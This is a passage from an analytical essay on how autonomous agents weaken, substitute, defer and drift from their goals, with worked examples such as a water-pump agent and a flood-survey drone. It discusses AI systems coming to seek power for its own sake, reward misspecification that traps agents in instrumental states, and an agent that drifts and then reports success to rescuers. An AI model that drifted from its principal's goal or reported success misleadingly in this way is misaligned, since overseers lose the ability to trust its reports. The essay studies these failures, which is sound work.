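A third remedy is to make every weakening temporary. Chu and colleagues built a system that weakens a requirement when conditions deteriorate and strengthens it again when they improve. They tested it on a simulated underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline. Ideally, the vehicle regains sight of the pipeline within 5 seconds of losing it, but in murky water it is allowed up to 15 seconds. Its thrusters should provide more than 100 newtons, but after a failure it may continue with anything above 50. An optimisation program looks for the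 smallest weakening that makes the requirement achievable and, once conditions improve, for the largest possible strengthening.

The designer sets both ends of each range. The lower end is the weakest requirement allowed, and the upper end is the original requirement, which gives the system a fixed target to return to. The range also prevents sideways moves, because the system may adopt only requirements between the two ends, and the original requirement entails all of them.

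In 100 random scenarios, the vehicle inspected an average of 86 metres of pipeline, compared with 50 metres for one controlled by an existing adaptation system. The first vehicle's results also varied more. The existing system used a fixed list of responses, while the new one planned its actions for each situation and also adjusted its requirements. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from changing the requirements.

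The method needs a model that predicts how the vehicle and its surroundings will behave, and real currents may not match those predictions. The calculations added an average of 0.35 seconds per control cycle, out of the 0.5 seconds available. The system failed to find a solution in under 2% of the cycles in which it tried to adapt. As one remedy, Chu and colleagues suggest allowing a wider range of requirements, which could mean lowering the floor. They also advise against using the method for strict safety requirements, such as avoiding collisions, where no weaker version is acceptable.

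Restoring a goal works well for a pipeline inspection because the vehicle can do better on the next stretch. If a builder has already stacked the blocks without mortar and mortar then arrives, the original goal may be achievable again, but the builder would have to take the tower apart first.

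## Replacing a goal with a substitute

Replacing a goal with an equivalent one, unlike eroding or generalizing the goal, is supposed to give the principal exactly the same result. Whether it does depends on what makes the two goals equivalent.

### Equivalence that depends on a belief

Two goals are logically equivalent if every possible outcome satisfies both or neither. "Leave neither strip unsurveyed" and "survey both strips" are equivalent in this sense. If one goal is equivalent to a second and the second to a third, the first is also equivalent to the third. An agent could therefore make any number of such substitutions and still be pursuing its original goal.

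Other substitutions rely on a fact about the world. Suppose a water company puts an agent in charge of its pumps and gives it the goal that the town has water. The agent cannot check every tap, but it can measure the level of the reservoir. It believes that the pipes are intact and that the town has no other supply, so the town will have water exactly when the reservoir is above three metres. It therefore adopts the goal of keeping the reservoir above three metres. In symbols:

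B ⊨ (town has water ↔ reservoir above three metres)

B stands for the agent's beliefs. The formula means that in every outcome consistent with B, either both goals hold or neither does. It implies nothing about outcomes in which B is false.

| Pipes | Reservoir | Original goal: town has water | Substitute: reservoir above three metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Above three metres | Met | Met |
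| Intact | Below three metres | Not met | Not met |
| Broken | Above three metres | Not met | Met |
| Broken | Below three metres | Not met | Not met |

If the main pipe breaks while the reservoir is full, the agent still meets its substitute goal even though the town has no water. The agent may even make things worse, because as the level falls it pumps in more water, which also escapes through the break. Conversely, if the company sends tankers, the town may have water while the reservoir is low, and the agent will treat this as a failure. Since either goal can be met without the other, the substitute is neither weaker nor stronger than the original.

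In a chain of these substitutions, the last goal depends on every belief along the way. Suppose the agent next replaces "the reservoir is above three metres" with "the gauge reads more than three metres", because it believes the gauge is accurate. For the reading to show whether the town has water, the gauge must be accurate and the pipes must be intact. An agent that checks only the belief behind its latest substitution will find that the gauge is accurate and miss a broken pipe.

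An agent can also mistake one kind of equivalence for the other. If its model of the town leaves out the pipes, the link between the reservoir and the taps will seem to hold without exception. The agent could then prove the two goals equivalent, but the proof would be only as reliable as the model.

### Preferring a goal, other things being equal

Before judging a substitute for a goal, it helps to know what makes something a goal. Classical planning divides outcomes into those that satisfy the goal and those that do not. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) argues that this division is too crude a basis for choosing actions. In the paper's example, a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas might get them quickly or slowly, and might slip on a peel along the way. Many outcomes with bananas are worse than many outcomes without them, so having a goal cannot mean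 preferring every outcome that satisfies it to every outcome that does not.

Their alternative is to compare outcomes that differ only in whether they satisfy the goal. Let γ (gamma) be a condition such as having bananas, and let b describe everything else about an outcome. Then γ is a goal if, for every b that is possible both with and without γ,

(γ, b) ≿ (¬γ, b)

The symbol ≿ means "is at least as good as", and ¬γ means that γ is false. Wellman and Doyle call γ a strict goal if it also makes the outcome better for at least one b. Achieving a goal may make no difference in some circumstances, but it must not make the outcome worse in any.

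By this definition, a high reservoir level can remain a goal after the pipe breaks, because it is better than a low level when the pipe is intact and makes no difference when the pipe is broken. But if water from the break floods people's cellars, a high level is worse than a low one. It then stops being a goal, and an agent that maintains it is working against the company.

Wellman and Doyle found that whether something counts as a goal can also depend on how the outcomes are described. In their example, a person prefers to wear a raincoat in the rain but not in dry weather, so wearing one is not a goal in general. However, it can count as a goal if the description lets us compare wearing the coat with not wearing it only when it rains. Similarly, a high reservoir will look like an unconditional goal to a designer who considers only days when the pipes work.

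They suggest several ways to repair such a goal, and each also applies to the water example. The designer could use a more fundamental goal, such as "I am dry" for the raincoat or "the town has water" for the reservoir. The designer could also make the goal conditional, so that the planner must keep the reservoir above three metres only while the pipes are intact. A third option is to build the condition into the goal itself, as in "either the pipes are broken or the reservoir is above three metres", but a planner given this goal without further restrictions could satisfy it by breaking the pipes.

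### Why subgoaling can fail

Planners constantly combine goals and split them up. Because Wellman and Doyle treat a condition as the set of outcomes in which it holds, replacing a goal with a logically equivalent one changes nothing. They also proved that if γ is a goal, then so are "γ and γ′" and "γ or γ′" for any other condition γ′, given a suitable description of outcomes. For "γ and γ′", a suitable description holds γ′ fixed, so the combined condition can change only when γ′ is true, and then it changes exactly when γ does.

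A combination can be a goal even if its parts are not, which creates a problem for planners that divide a goal into subgoals. Suppose the water company wants the main shut off and a crew repairing it. If a crew is at work, shutting off the main helps, because the crew can't repair a pipe under pressure. Without a crew, shutting it off only deprives people of whatever water still reaches them. A planner that splits the goal into "the main is shut" and "a crew is at work" might shut the main, fail to get a crew, and leave the town worse off.

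Alternatives can fail in a similar way. Dirty water from the river is better than no water, so the company may want water from either the river or tankers. But if clean water is already arriving by tanker, adding river water contaminates it, so "water from the river" is not a goal in its own right. Wellman and Doyle attribute the general problem to the side effects a subgoal may have besides contributing to the larger goal.

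Their semantics covers only whether a condition is desirable. They deliberately leave out commitment, or how long an agent should keep pursuing a goal it has adopted.

### Subgoals that outlive their purpose

Suppose the crew arrives and repairs the pipe. The agent should now reopen the main. But if the agent has stored "keep the main shut" as a separate goal, without a link to the goal it served, completing the repair does not automatically remove that subgoal.

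Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, addressed this kind of problem by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. Rao and Georgeff, in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, summarise two of the possibilities. An agent with fanatical commitment keeps its goal until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. An agent with relativized commitment may also drop the goal when some other condition no longer holds, such as its reason for having the goal. After the repair, a fanatical agent would keep the main shut because it still can, while an agent whose commitment was relative to the repair would reopen the main.

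Khan and Lespérance argue in *Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change* that an agent should drop a subgoal when its parent goal is dropped, achieved or impossible. Their method stores the subgoal together with its parent. In their example, an agent that wants to be rich adopts the subgoal of working hard. It keeps "be rich" in its list of goals and adds the entry "be rich and work hard" at a lower priority. If the agent later drops the goal of being rich, it removes every entry that implies being rich, so the subgoal goes too. If it drops only the subgoal, the original entry remains.

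This keeps the subgoal attached to its parent, but it does not store the belief that hard work leads to wealth. Suppose the agent learns that hard work will not make it rich, although an inheritance might. It could still be rich and work hard at the same time, so the method does not remove the combined entry. The agent can therefore keep working hard in order to get rich, even after learning that the work will not make it rich.

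### Handing a subgoal to another agent

When one agent delegates a subgoal to another, the link to the parent goal is lost unless it is also passed on. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) studies a setting in which a subordinate agent receives an instruction but sees neither the original task nor the delegating agent's reasoning. The instruction may be a rephrased part of the task with some of the context missing. If the water agent tells a separate valve controller only to keep the main shut, the controller cannot work out that it should stop when the repair is finished.

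The controller then depends on a message cancelling the request. Khan and Lespérance describe an earlier model in which an agent keeps a requested goal until the requester cancels it, even after learning that the goal is impossible. This protects the requester from an agent that gives up too easily. But if the cancellation is lost, as messages were in Rizzo and colleagues' aircraft simulation, the main could stay shut indefinitely.

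Each added layer of delegation is another point where the purpose of a task can be lost. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that context may be compressed as a task passes from a user to a supervising agent and on to its sub-agents. A sub-agent can then succeed at its own task while damaging the user's broader purpose. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), which tests groups of agents on office work, lists requests with too little information among the recurring causes of failure. In that benchmark, the missing information usually left the second agent unable to act, which made the problem visible, whereas the valve controller has enough information to keep doing the wrong thing.

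Subgoals can also take over when the overall goal is still available. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong et al., 2026) uses "goal drift" for cases in which a temporary subgoal dominates the overall goal. In one example, an agent has to identify an actress and then use her name to answer a further question. It finds her in its first search but makes three more searches about the same film. In another, a verifier keeps rejecting answers that already satisfy the task. Neither agent's stated goal has changed, and each action looks reasonable on its own.

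Shen and colleagues trained a separate supervisor agent to monitor other agents' work against the overall goal and intervene when needed. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, it raised a single agent's score by 6.66 points with fewer than one intervention per task, compared with 1.84 points for an untrained supervisor. With a team of five agents, the trained supervisor added 5.34 points, while an untrained one made the results worse. These gains suggest that keeping track of the overall goal helps, but they do not show how much of the improvement came from correcting misplaced subgoals, because the training rewarded any intervention that led to a better answer, including the correction of ordinary mistakes.

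### Means that become ends

People also lose track of why they are doing something. Merton described how this happens in bureaucracies in a 1940 essay, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). An organisation needs its officials to behave reliably, so it encourages devotion to the rules and, to be safe, encourages more of it than the work requires. Officials then start to value the rules for their own sake. Merton called this displacement of goals, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value".

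His example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. The authorities decided that the expedition had interrupted his residence, although he had travelled on a ship flying the American flag to a region that America had grounds to claim. If the rule was meant to test an applicant's ties to the country, the officials applied it where it did not serve that purpose.

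Merton's explanation relies on features of human organisations. Promotion by seniority and the prospect of a pension reward officials for following the rules. Colleagues who expect to spend their careers together defend their shared interests and take pride in established routines. Officials may therefore resist changing a rule even after somebody points out that it has stopped working.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) describes intrinsification, a similar process in individuals, in which an instrumental goal, wanted for the sake of something else, becomes an intrinsic goal, wanted for itself. The main example is money. People first want it for what it buys, but pleasure often follows spending it, and the brain comes to associate money with pleasure. Eventually, receiving money can be rewarding even for someone with nothing to spend it on.

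They suggest that the same could happen to an AI system through reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens rewarded behaviour. If some condition often accompanied success, the system might start to seek that condition for its own sake. They are particularly concerned about power because it helps with many different goals. They call this part of their paper speculative and note that such drift requires agents that keep adapting after training.

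A related failure can occur if the training reward itself favours the means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves this for an artificial world with three states. An agent waits in a common state, passes through an instrumental state where it loses 1 point, and reaches a final state where it gains M points before returning to the common state. If M is 20 and the agent has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving the common state at each step, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step.

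Suppose the training reward mistakenly gives 1 point for the instrumental state instead of deducting 1. Under this reward, a full cycle earns 21 points in 102 steps, about 0.21 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 1 point per step. An agent that maximises this reward stays there forever and loses 1 point per step under the correct reward. Marklund and colleagues' theorem applies only to this small world, but they expect similar trouble wherever the final goal is hard to revisit and a less rewarding step towards it is easy to repeat. In an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

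Language models may also pick up such associations in training. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed an agent in a simple maze where it needed a key to open a door. It reached the exit in every run. When the experimenters removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs. They conjecture that it had learned from games to associate keys with progress. The door was missing from the start of those runs, so the key was never a useful subgoal. This differs from the tests in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), where agents must switch from an instrumental goal back to the main one. The result is consistent with the conjecture, but misreading the maze could also explain some of the detours.

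A symbolic agent, which stores its goals as explicit statements and changes them by fixed rules, can keep a subgoal too long without any of these mechanisms. The water agent keeps the substitute because its software has no rule for removing it when the pipes break. This can happen after a single substitution, and repeated success does not make the substitute harder to remove, whereas displacement and intrinsification build up through repetition. An engineer could fix the problem by adding one rule, while an organisation would have to change its officials' attitudes and a developer might have to retrain a model.

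Merton's analysis applies to the water agent in one respect. Officials get into trouble when they apply a rule in conditions its writers did not foresee, and the agent fails for the same reason.

### Keeping a substitute for too long

One could object that adopting substitutes is not wrong, because every plan needs them. The water agent can act only on pumps and valves, and it needs something measurable to decide whether to run them. Wellman and Doyle themselves defend goals as useful approximations to an agent's full preferences, which may take too much computation to use directly. A goal narrows the search for a plan and gives the agent a simple test for when to stop.

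The objection is right about adopting substitutes. While the pipes are intact, keeping the reservoir above three metres is a sensible way to supply the town. The agent goes wrong if it keeps that goal after it stops believing the pipes are intact. If the pipes were already broken when the agent adopted the goal, its first mistake was the false belief, but it would still need to drop the goal once it learned they were broken.

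Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox (2019), in *Explanation-based Goal Monitors for Autonomous Agents*, built an agent that can replace one goal with another. Its task, in a version of the video game Minecraft, is to collect seven pieces of wood. When its health suddenly falls, it considers two explanations, a skeleton archer nearby or an arrow trap. It forms one goal to get rid of the skeleton and another to get rid of the trap, and pursues the first while the second waits. A monitor links each goal to the assumption behind it. If the agent comes to believe that there is no skeleton, it drops the first goal and turns to the second. If it sees a trap, it switches at once. This agent did better than one that could explain surprises and form new goals but never checked whether those goals were still justified.

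The game had only two dangers of this kind, and the designers had described both in advance. In a larger world, an agent cannot monitor everything. Veloso, Pollack and Cox, in *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, proposed that a planner should monitor the features of the world on which it based its decisions. For the water agent, these include the state of the pipes only if its model contains pipes and it considered them when planning.

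Monitoring also depends on what the agent can observe. If the water company has no pressure sensors in the town, the main can break while the agent still believes it is intact. When a monitor detects the break, the agent has to return to the goal of supplying the town and look for another way to achieve it, such as calling for tankers. It can do so only if it kept that goal when it adopted the substitute.

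## Postponing a goal

An agent that cannot pursue a goal now may be able to defer it instead of changing it, which means keeping the goal but putting off work on it. The submarine that heard sonar pings did this when it broke off its survey and resumed it later. Deferral does not determine when, or whether, the agent will return to the goal, though it can seem like the safest response to trouble because it leaves the goal exactly as the principal gave it.

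### How a goal waits

Aha describes deferring a goal as moving it back to an earlier stage of the goal lifecycle. The goal stays on the agent's agenda because the agent still considers it worth pursuing when conditions improve, whereas the agent forgets a goal it drops. The agent selects from its agenda again in each decision cycle.

Roberts and colleagues propose that the agent choose among its goals using a table called goal memory. Each row is a goal and each column is a criterion. One criterion is priority, a goal's importance relative to other goals, which can change with the agent's situation. Another favours goals that are closer to execution, so that the agent tends to finish what it has started. A third, inertia, is a bias against moving a goal out of its current stage. It depends partly on the goal's staleness, the number of time steps since it last changed stage.

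These criteria can work against a deferred goal. Moving the goal back a stage lowers its score for closeness to execution, which favors whatever goal displaced it. Roberts and colleagues do not specify a formula for inertia, but if inertia grows with staleness, a goal becomes harder to revive the longer it waits.

### Starvation

Computer scientists say that a task starves when it waits forever because other tasks always go first. Suppose a submarine can complete one goal per cycle and has the goal of surveying the northern strip, with a priority of 10. In every cycle its sonar detects a new object, and inspecting that object has a priority of 11, so the submarine inspects it instead. The submarine follows its selection rule correctly and keeps the survey goal, but it never surveys the strip.

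The submarine would have behaved in exactly the same way if it had retracted the survey goal at the start, but anyone who compared its agenda with the laboratory's instructions would then have noticed that the survey was missing. After a thousand deferrals, the survey is still listed in its original wording. The submarine now pursues only inspections, although it has not weakened, widened or replaced any goal.

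Postponing the survey may be the best use of the submarine's time. After 100 cycles, it has had 101 goals and time for only 100. It earns 1,100 points if it skips the survey and 1,099 if it skips one inspection instead. If the points fully measure what the laboratory wants, the submarine has chosen correctly. The laboratory still has a problem, because it sees the survey on the agenda, assumes the submarine will get to it, and doesn't send another vehicle.

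Starvation can occur without numerical priorities. Kondrakunta and colleagues' agent ranks crisis goals above the tasks it was sent to do, so a steady run of crises could postpone those tasks indefinitely. The rescue boat that kept its goals in a stack could also postpone its survey indefinitely if it kept adding new goals above it.

### Ageing and deadlines

A common remedy is ageing, which raises a goal's priority the longer it waits. Suppose the survey gains 0.1 per cycle and ties go to the newer goal. The survey loses the first 11 cycles, the last of them on a tie at 11.0, and comes first in the 12th, when its priority reaches 11.1.

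Ageing raises a goal's priority as it waits, whether or not the goal has become more important. At the same rate, after 101 cycles, a goal of photographing a reef with an initial priority of 1 would outrank a new goal of inspecting an object, even if that object might be a mine. A designer could prevent this by capping the increase, but a goal that has reached the cap can starve again if higher-priority goals keep arriving.

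Ageing also does not give the agent more time. If two objects appeared in every cycle, the survey would come first after 22 cycles, but the backlog would grow by one goal per cycle, so later goals would wait longer and longer.

A deadline limits the delay directly. The agent can calculate the latest time it can start the survey and still finish, and give the survey precedence from then on. But a deadline reflects urgency rather than importance, so a routine report due at noon could displace an inspection of a possible mine if the inspection has no deadline. If the agent misses the deadline, "survey the strip by Friday" becomes impossible and the agent may drop it. Dropping it turns the deferral into a retraction, though the goal's absence from the agenda is at least visible.

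Deadlines can also encourage late starts, even in a planner that makes no mistakes. Fischer's *Read This Paper Later* (1999) models a student who must complete a fixed number of hours of work before a deadline and has the remaining hours for leisure. The student prefers to have leisure sooner, so the best plan puts more leisure at the beginning and more work at the end. In one version of the model, the student values each day's leisure at 95% of the previous day's, and leisure falls by 5% a day. A student who starts with 20 hours of leisure and 4 of work would work about 16.5 hours on the twentieth day.

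Fischer found that people would need to be extremely impatient for this to explain serious procrastination. An artificial agent could be that impatient, though, because its designer chooses how heavily it discounts the future. The plan also leaves the most work for the end, when an unexpected current or a failed thruster would be hardest to make up for. Intermediate deadlines, such as one for each part of the strip, would spread the work more evenly.

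Agents that share a task have another reason to wait. In *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith study tasks that a group can complete only if its members perform an action a certain number of times before a deadline. Each agent wants the group to succeed but wants to perform the action as few times as possible. The researchers found that an agent tends to delay its contribution when it cannot see the other agents' inner workings.

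### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque approached the problem by defining what it means for an agent to be committed to a goal. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, sets out their definition of a persistent goal p:

P-GOAL(p) ≡ GOAL(LATER p) ∧ BEL(¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p), ¬GOAL(LATER p))

The first part means that the agent has the goal of p becoming true later, and the second means that it believes p is false now. The symbol □ means "always", so the last part means that the agent can't give up the goal until it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true. This is the fanatical commitment that kept the water main shut after the repair.

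The submarine that keeps postponing its survey satisfies this definition, because it has the goal of surveying the strip, believes it has not yet done so, and has not given up. Persistence therefore does not distinguish an agent that is working towards a goal from one that keeps putting it off.

Cohen and Levesque tried to exclude endless postponement with an assumption called "no infinite persistence". It states that every agent eventually stops having the goal of making p true later:

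◇¬GOAL(LATER p)

The symbol ◇ means "eventually". This one assumption is meant to rule out both trying forever and procrastinating forever. Combined with the definition, it implies that the agent must eventually give up its goal, and that before doing so it must believe the goal achieved or impossible. If the agent never concludes that the goal is impossible, and is always right when it believes the goal achieved, then the goal must come true.

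The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that this proof does not require anyone to act. In his example, which Creel recounts, Singh adopts the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, is on top of Mount Everest. The theory implies that Kohl will get there even if neither man tries, as long as Singh never decides this is impossible and would be right about whether it had happened.

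To fix this, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in a paper also called *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, added an assumption of "no infinite deferral". An agent with a persistent goal must eventually form an intention to achieve it, unless the agent will conclude that the goal is impossible before giving it up. An intention here includes a plan that the agent believes will achieve the goal. The goal then comes true if the agent is right about its plan, so success now depends on what the agent does.

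The assumption specifies which agents the theory describes, but not how to build one. An engineer would need a selection rule that selects every pending goal within a finite number of cycles. Ageing can do this if the priority of new goals is capped, only finitely many arrive in each cycle, and no goal takes forever to complete. The agent would also need a planner that can find a plan when a goal's turn comes, and a way to recognise impossible goals so that they do not keep taking up turns.

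Even then, "eventually" sets no time limit. A submarine that surveyed the strip after a million cycles would satisfy the assumption, and no finite period of observation could prove that an agent had violated it. A principal who wants to check the age of deferred goals has to set a maximum age.

### Akerlof's model of procrastination

People also postpone things they sincerely intend to do. While living abroad, the economist George Akerlof agreed to send a box of clothes to his friend Joseph Stiglitz in the United States. According to The New Yorker, every morning for more than eight months he decided to send it the next morning. He finally added the clothes to another friend's shipment shortly before he went home.

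*Procrastination and Obedience* (Akerlof, 1991) models how repeated decisions to postpone a task can add up to a large loss, even though each causes only a small one. In the model, effort required today is more salient, or vivid, than the same effort tomorrow. Suppose the effort of sending a box is equivalent to losing 20 points, and each day of delay loses 1 point. If effort today feels 10% greater than effort tomorrow, sending the box today feels like losing 22 points, while sending it tomorrow feels like losing 20 + 1 = 21, so the person waits. The comparison is the same the next day, so the person waits again. After 30 days, the box is still unsent and the person has lost 30 points through delay, more than the 20 points of effort needed to send it.

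The delay continues because each day's loss is small. If the daily loss were 3 points, tomorrow's total would be 23, and the person would send the box immediately.

Fischer points out that salience alone cannot explain indefinite delay. The person must also wrongly believe each day that tomorrow will be different. Someone who expected to keep postponing would compare sending the box today with sending it much later. In the example, even a three-day wait would mean losing 23 points, so that person might wait a day or two but not for months.

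Some of this also applies to artificial agents. Many choose again in every cycle, and each postponement may do very little harm. But software does not automatically treat a unit of battery charge as more valuable today than tomorrow. Anderson and Block (1995), in *Procrastination, Obedience, and Public Policy*, dispute that salience matters, even in people. An engineer can settle the question for a symbolic agent by reading the rule that compares present and future losses.

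Unlike salience, ordinary discounting does not by itself make an agent postpone a goal. In Roberts and colleagues' formal model, the agent multiplies the value of future rewards by a constant factor γ for each time step. They call such an agent myopic because it gives less weight to distant rewards. But if completing a task now is worth V, completing it one step later is worth γV, which is less whenever V is positive. If nothing else changes, the agent should therefore act now. *Procrastination Talk* (2014) makes the same point about people whose preferences are consistent over time. The submarine postpones its survey because a new object appears in every cycle.

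The submarine behaves as if it mistakenly expected no more interruptions. Its selection rule makes no forecasts and compares the survey of the strip only with goals already on the agenda, so it ignores objects that will appear later. An agent that could predict new objects would recognise that deferring the survey now probably meant never doing it, and it could tell the laboratory.

### When deferral is the better choice

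Deferring a goal is easier to undo than changing it. To undo an erosion, an agent needs a copy of the stronger goal, and to undo a substitution, it needs to know which goal the substitute was serving. A deferred goal is still on the agenda, so the agent only has to select it. In Khan and Lespérance's *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, when a lower-priority goal conflicts with other goals or with what the agent knows, the agent makes it inactive instead of dropping it permanently. The goal can become active again if circumstances change. Deferral can also spare the agent a step that is hard to reverse, such as stacking blocks without mortar.

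This advantage lasts only as long as the agent keeps the goal. A language-model agent might write "finish the survey later" in its working text and then lose that line during compaction, which would turn the deferral into a retraction. The chance to achieve the goal can also disappear. A rescue boat that defers a search can resume it an hour later, but the people in the water may not have survived.

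Waiting to pursue the original goal can also prevent the agent from achieving a weaker one. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) shows that a person may pass up an attractive option because they plan to complete a better one, which they then never complete. It also shows that people may procrastinate more over important goals than over unimportant ones. A submarine could make a similar mistake without any human weakness. If it has enough power to survey 80% of a region but waits for a chance to survey all of it, it may end up surveying none of it.

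In that case the submarine could survey 80% now and defer the remaining 20%. The laboratory would receive a useful result, and the agenda would still show what was missing. To keep the rest from being postponed indefinitely, the laboratory would have to set a date by which the submarine must either finish the survey or report that it cannot.

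## Whether reasonable steps can add up to an unwanted goal

Substituting, widening, eroding or postponing a goal can each be a sensible response to trouble. On a long task, an agent may do all of these in turn. The following invented case shows how a series of such changes can go wrong.

### A flood survey

A river has flooded part of a district with 1,000 buildings. Water has entered 300 houses, and the other 700 buildings are dry. The rescue service sends out a drone with the goal of finding people stranded by the flood.

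The drone cannot reliably recognise people from the air, so it substitutes a goal it can measure, photographing every flooded house. Rescuers can then look for people in the pictures. After dark its flood detector fails, so it widens the goal to photographing every building. This would drain the battery, so it erodes the goal to 60% of the buildings, or 600. Finally, it defers the lanes where the radio signal is poor. These are the flooded lanes, because the water has knocked out the transmitters there.

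The drone photographs 600 dry buildings and reports success. It never returns to the lanes it deferred, because it has already met its goal.

| Change | Reason | Goal after the change | Flooded houses the goal guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | The drone cannot recognise people | Photograph every flooded house | 300 |
| Generalization | The flood detector fails | Photograph every building | 300 |
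| Erosion | The battery is limited | Photograph 60% of the buildings | 0 |
| Deferral | The signal is poor in some lanes | The same, with those lanes last | 0 |

The erosion removes the guarantee, because the drone can now meet its goal without photographing any flooded houses. But if it had chosen 600 buildings at random, it would have photographed about 180 flooded houses on average. The deferral would also have done little harm on its own, because a drone that had to photograph every building would eventually have reached the flooded lanes. Together, the two changes left the rescuers with no useful pictures.

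The order of the changes matters too. Suppose that before dark the drone had eroded its goal to photographing 60% of the flooded houses, or 180. When the detector failed, it would have needed a wider goal that still guaranteed photographs of at least 180 flooded houses. Only 700 buildings are dry, so any 880 buildings must include at least 180 flooded houses. The drone would have had to photograph 880 buildings or report that it could not.

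The agent could also have carelessly replaced "flooded houses" with "buildings" and again ended up with the goal of photographing 60% of the buildings. A check that achieving the wider goal also achieves the previous one would have caught this mistake. The same check would have allowed the replacement in the original order, because photographing every building includes photographing every flooded house.

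### The argument

The flood survey illustrates a general argument with four premises:

1. The agent judges each change against its current goal.
2. One goal can be close enough to a second, and the second close enough to a third, even though the first and third are too far apart.
3. Later changes do not reliably undo earlier ones.
4. Nothing compares the resulting goal with the original.

If all four hold, a series of changes that each pass the agent's test can lead to a goal that would have failed the same test at the start. This shows that such drift is possible, but not how often it happens in real agents.

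An agent's design determines whether it judges changes only against its current goal and whether anything checks the result. Cox's function β takes only the current state and the current goal, so the argument that reasonable steps can add up to an unwanted goal applies to it unless a designer adds a comparison with the original goal. The argument does not apply in the same way to Chu and colleagues' pipeline inspector, which can weaken each requirement only within a fixed range that has the original requirement at the top.

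A comparison with the original goal also has to measure the right thing. If the drone had compared the number of photographs, it would have found that its final goal required 600, while the earlier goal of photographing every flooded house required only 300. It could then have concluded that it was doing more than the rescue service needed.

### When "close enough" fails to carry over

Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, show how ignoring small differences can lead to inconsistent choices. In an example adapted from the psychologist Amos Tversky, an employer compares three job applicants:

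| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

The employer treats a one-point difference in intelligence as negligible. X and Y differ by one point, so the employer prefers X, who has more experience. The employer prefers Y to Z for the same reason. But X and Z differ by two points, which is enough to outweigh experience, so the employer prefers Z to X. Tversky produced this pattern in experiments by offering people a series of options that each differed only slightly from the next on the most important measure.

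An agent could make the same mistake with its goals. If it treats a cut of two percentage points in coverage as negligible, it will make such a cut whenever that saves a useful amount of power. Twenty such cuts would reduce its coverage from 100% to 60%, a reduction it might have rejected as a single change.

Entailment, logical equivalence and consistent preferences are transitive. If the principal prefers each new goal to the one before, and nothing else changes, the principal must also prefer the last goal to the first.

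The argument therefore depends on either a tolerance for small losses or a change in circumstances. In the flood survey, circumstances changed when the battery ran low, which made covering 60% of the buildings better than trying to cover them all and failing. This does not mean that the rescue service would have preferred the reduced survey at takeoff, when the battery was full.

### How far small steps can go

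Suppose we can measure the distance d between any two goals, and each change moves the goal by at most e. The triangle inequality, which says that a direct route is never longer than a detour, then limits the total movement after n changes:

d(g₀, gₙ) ≤ d(g₀, g₁) + d(g₁, g₂) + … + d(gₙ₋₁, gₙ) ≤ ne

Here g₀ is the original goal and gₙ is the goal after n changes. The limit grows with every change, so small steps can add up to a large movement. The principal can use the limit to decide how many changes to allow before a check. If a total movement of 10 points is acceptable and each change moves the goal by at most 2, the agent can make five changes before anyone needs to check the result.

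This only works if the distance reflects what the principal cares about. The drone's deferral did not change the wording of its goal, so a measure based on wording would have given a distance of zero.

A goal reaches the limit of ne only if every step goes in the same direction. Suppose instead that each change is equally likely to raise or lower coverage by e, regardless of the earlier changes. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the individual changes, then the average of their squared total is

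E[(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)²] = ne²

Each squared term contributes e², while products such as x₁x₂ are positive as often as negative and average out to zero. The average squared distance from the start is therefore ne². Its square root, the typical distance, is e√n, which grows with the number of changes. After 100 unbiased changes of one point each, the typical distance is 10 points, compared with a possible maximum of 100, because the changes partly cancel out.

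Goal changes are likely to be biased, however, because agents often change a goal when they are failing to achieve it. Such a goal is usually too hard, so its replacement will usually be easier. If 60 out of 100 one-point changes lower coverage and 40 raise it, coverage ends up 20 points lower. With the same bias, 400 changes would lower it by 80 points on average, while the typical random variation around that average would only double, from about 10 points to about 20. Over a long enough chain, even a slight bias has a larger effect than chance. If an agent changes its goal only when it is failing and always chooses an easier one, no change will cancel another.

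Specialization can have the opposite effect, but how much it helps depends on whether the agent gets as many chances to strengthen its goals as to weaken them.

### The chance of an unacceptable step

So far, every step has been acceptable by the agent's own test. Long chains also give an agent more opportunities to make a change that is unacceptable in itself. If each change independently has a 98% chance of being acceptable, the chance that 50 changes all are is

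0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The chance that all 50 changes are acceptable is about 36%, and the chance that every change so far is acceptable drops below one half at the 35th. For the principal to be 95% sure that all 50 are acceptable, each would need about a 99.9% chance of being acceptable.

Independence means that the chance of one change being acceptable doesn't depend on whether the others are, which is often unrealistic. Suppose 98% of drones have a sound map and make only acceptable changes, while 2% have a faulty map and make only unacceptable ones. Any given change still has a 98% chance of being acceptable, but so does an entire chain of 50. At the other extreme, suppose every chain of 50 contains exactly one unacceptable change, at a random position. Each change again has a 98% chance of being acceptable, but every chain includes an unacceptable one. If we don't know how the errors are related,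 we can say only that the chance of the whole chain being acceptable is between 0 and 98%.

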